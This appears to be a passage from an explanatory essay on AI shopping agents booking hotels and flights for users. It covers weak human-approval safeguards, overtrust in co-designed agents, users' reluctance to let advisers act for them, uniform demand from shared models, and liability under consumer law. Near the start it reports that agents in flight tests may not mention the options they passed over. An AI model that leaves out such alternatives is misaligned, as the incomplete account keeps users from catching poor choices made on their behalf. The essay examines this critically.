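The Wallet's approval step shows Ana the shop, items, total and card, so she can catch a wrong hotel or an unexpected total. It doesn't show the options the agent passed over. The flight tests showed that the agent may not mention them either, and a user who saw only the chosen flight would have no reason to object.

An assistant could also show the trade-off: "This room costs 20 euros more than the other one and has a harbour view, but you can't cancel it." Ana could check each part against the listings. Reusens and colleagues argue that their method can make a model's trade-offs more transparent, but they didn't show any trade-offs to users, so we don't know whether people would choose better with this information.

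Human confirmation is a weak safeguard on its own. In a study by Zheng and colleagues that tested it directly, people often accepted recommendations that broke a firm requirement, which should be easier to notice than a poor match with their taste.

People may be even less critical of an agent they helped to create. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build GPT-5 agents to represent them in decisions about home energy. The model first wrote a description of each person from a survey about their values, personality and home. In an interview, the person corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers were too different, the person's comments went into the description and the agent tried again.

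Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed afterwards that their agent represented their preferences well. But on a new set of questions, some agents almost always took the opposite side from their person, while others always agreed. The agents' answers were much more alike than the people's, and no agent chose the neutral option. The agents tended to cite general principles, while people mentioned details from their lives, such as a sick child or an evening in front of the television. The agents did best when most people gave the same answer, which is also when the personal description mattered least.

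One question was about slowing electric car charging when little renewable power is available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the idea and the person opposed it. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only their own agent.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The participants saw only a few tests, and most of these ended well because someone kept revising the description until the result was good. People also tend to accept flattering general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, and to like things they helped to make. Some participants changed their view after reading the agent's answer, so part of the agreement came from people moving towards the agent's position.

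With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common this is. It also had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Most participants were unfamiliar with energy policy and might themselves have answered differently on another day.

A better test is easy to design for hotel rooms. Ana could choose between ten pairs of rooms before seeing the agent's picks, and the developer could keep those choices out of the agent's description of her. The match rate on them would be better evidence than her impression of the agent. (In the lottery study, people did no better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them more accurately.)

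### Good advice and permission to act

The reasons an assistant gives may also affect how much people want to use it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an adviser's reasons from its decision. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user had to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. These are the replies for someone who puts friendship above achievement, with the share of choices that each kind of adviser received across all the dilemmas:

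| What the adviser shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Friendships last if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

A travel assistant could give Ana similar advice: "You love the sea, so take the street room and spend the savings on a boat trip." She might find this worth considering but still be annoyed if the assistant had already booked the street room.

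Park and colleagues then asked which of the advisers, if any, participants would use for new tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job applicants. When participants would only consult the adviser, they refused all three in 12% of choices. When it would act for them in the same situations, they refused all three in 38%. The adviser that shared only participants' reasons was then no longer the most popular, and neither of the others clearly took its place.

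The finding about reasons is less certain than it looks, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. Some participants may have chosen the "opposing" adviser simply because they agreed with its decision. The rise in refusals doesn't have this problem, but it comes from hypothetical tasks, none of which was a purchase.

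Fell's participants were also cautious at first. They all wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with their permission, and some expected to give it more independence as it earned their trust. That would be reasonable if their trust depended on how accurate the agent was. But if people come to trust an agent because they helped write its description, they may stop checking its choices too early.

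### When many people use the same agent

A mistaken default can also affect sellers and other buyers if enough people use the same model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, by Reusens and colleagues, describes how this could happen. The paper is a framework that connects existing research and sets out questions, and it doesn't test its predictions. It starts from the premise that a market's demand is the sum of what individual buyers will pay. If agents do the buying, the agents' values replace the users' own.

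Take the earlier example of a harbour view that half of all guests value at 150 euros and half at 10. Suppose 1,000 such guests use one agent, which knows nothing about them and values the view at the average of 80 euros. An update then lowers that value to 60. This is how many views the hotel would sell at different prices:

| Extra price of the view (euros) | Guests choose for themselves | Shared agent, view worth 80 | Shared agent after the update, view worth 60 |
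|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A hotel that charges 70 euros for the view would sell it to everyone before the update and to no one afterwards, although no guest's taste had changed. Real agents choose with some randomness, so the drop would be less abrupt. Still, in the ACES study, an update cut one watch's share by 25 percentage points.

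Reusens and colleagues suggest that demand may become more uniform because models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training data, and a few companies train them on much of the same text. They also describe reasons it could become more varied: different models have different values, and information about users can lead their agents to choose differently. In the example, 500 views would sell at all three prices if the agent knew how much each guest valued one. Adding randomness to the agents' answers would also make purchases more varied, but the extra variety would not reflect what each guest likes.

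Using several companies' models would help only where those models differ. Their choices of fitness watches differed sharply, but models from four companies all favored recent baby names.

Agents probably don't yet buy enough to affect most markets. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from them, according to *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* in The Indian Express. Shops can also keep agents out. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's agent, soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards Alexa. If other large shops did the same, Ana might need a different agent for each shop, and each would work for the seller.

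### Who answers for a room the user didn't want?

Reusens and colleagues report that there is no global consensus on who is to blame when an agent makes a poor decision. They think the question arises even when the user has approved the agent's recommendation, and argue that before people delegate to an agent, they should know how far they remain responsible.

The new payment systems mostly keep the existing division of responsibility. With the Wallet, the shop still handles delivery, returns and customer service, and the user keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) gives the example of an item that arrives faulty. These arrangements help Ana if the hotel has no room for her when she arrives. They are much less useful if her agent books the street room and she would have preferred the harbour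 room, because the hotel has provided what it sold and the Wallet has a record of her approval.

Consumer laws that predate today's shopping agents may still let Ana cancel a purchase, depending on what she bought and where she lives. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets people cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and the UK has a similar rule, but both exclude hotel rooms booked for specific dates. Under these rules, Ana could usually return headphones that her agent chose badly, but she might have to pay for a hotel room. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule covers some sales made at home or at temporary locations, but not online purchases.

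An agent that is unsure of Ana's taste therefore has a reason to prefer a refundable booking. In the hotel study, the models valued the right to cancel several times as highly as the guests did, which looked like a mistake. Some of that extra value could be justified when an agent makes the booking, because a refund also protects Ana against the agent's errors if she notices them in time to cancel. There is no evidence that the models took this into account.

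Approving purchases in advance will make it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose Ana authorises "a hotel room for up to 200 euros" and the agent books the street-facing room. She would have the wrong room even though the agent followed her instructions, and the record would show that she accepted the price limit but not that she ever saw the room.
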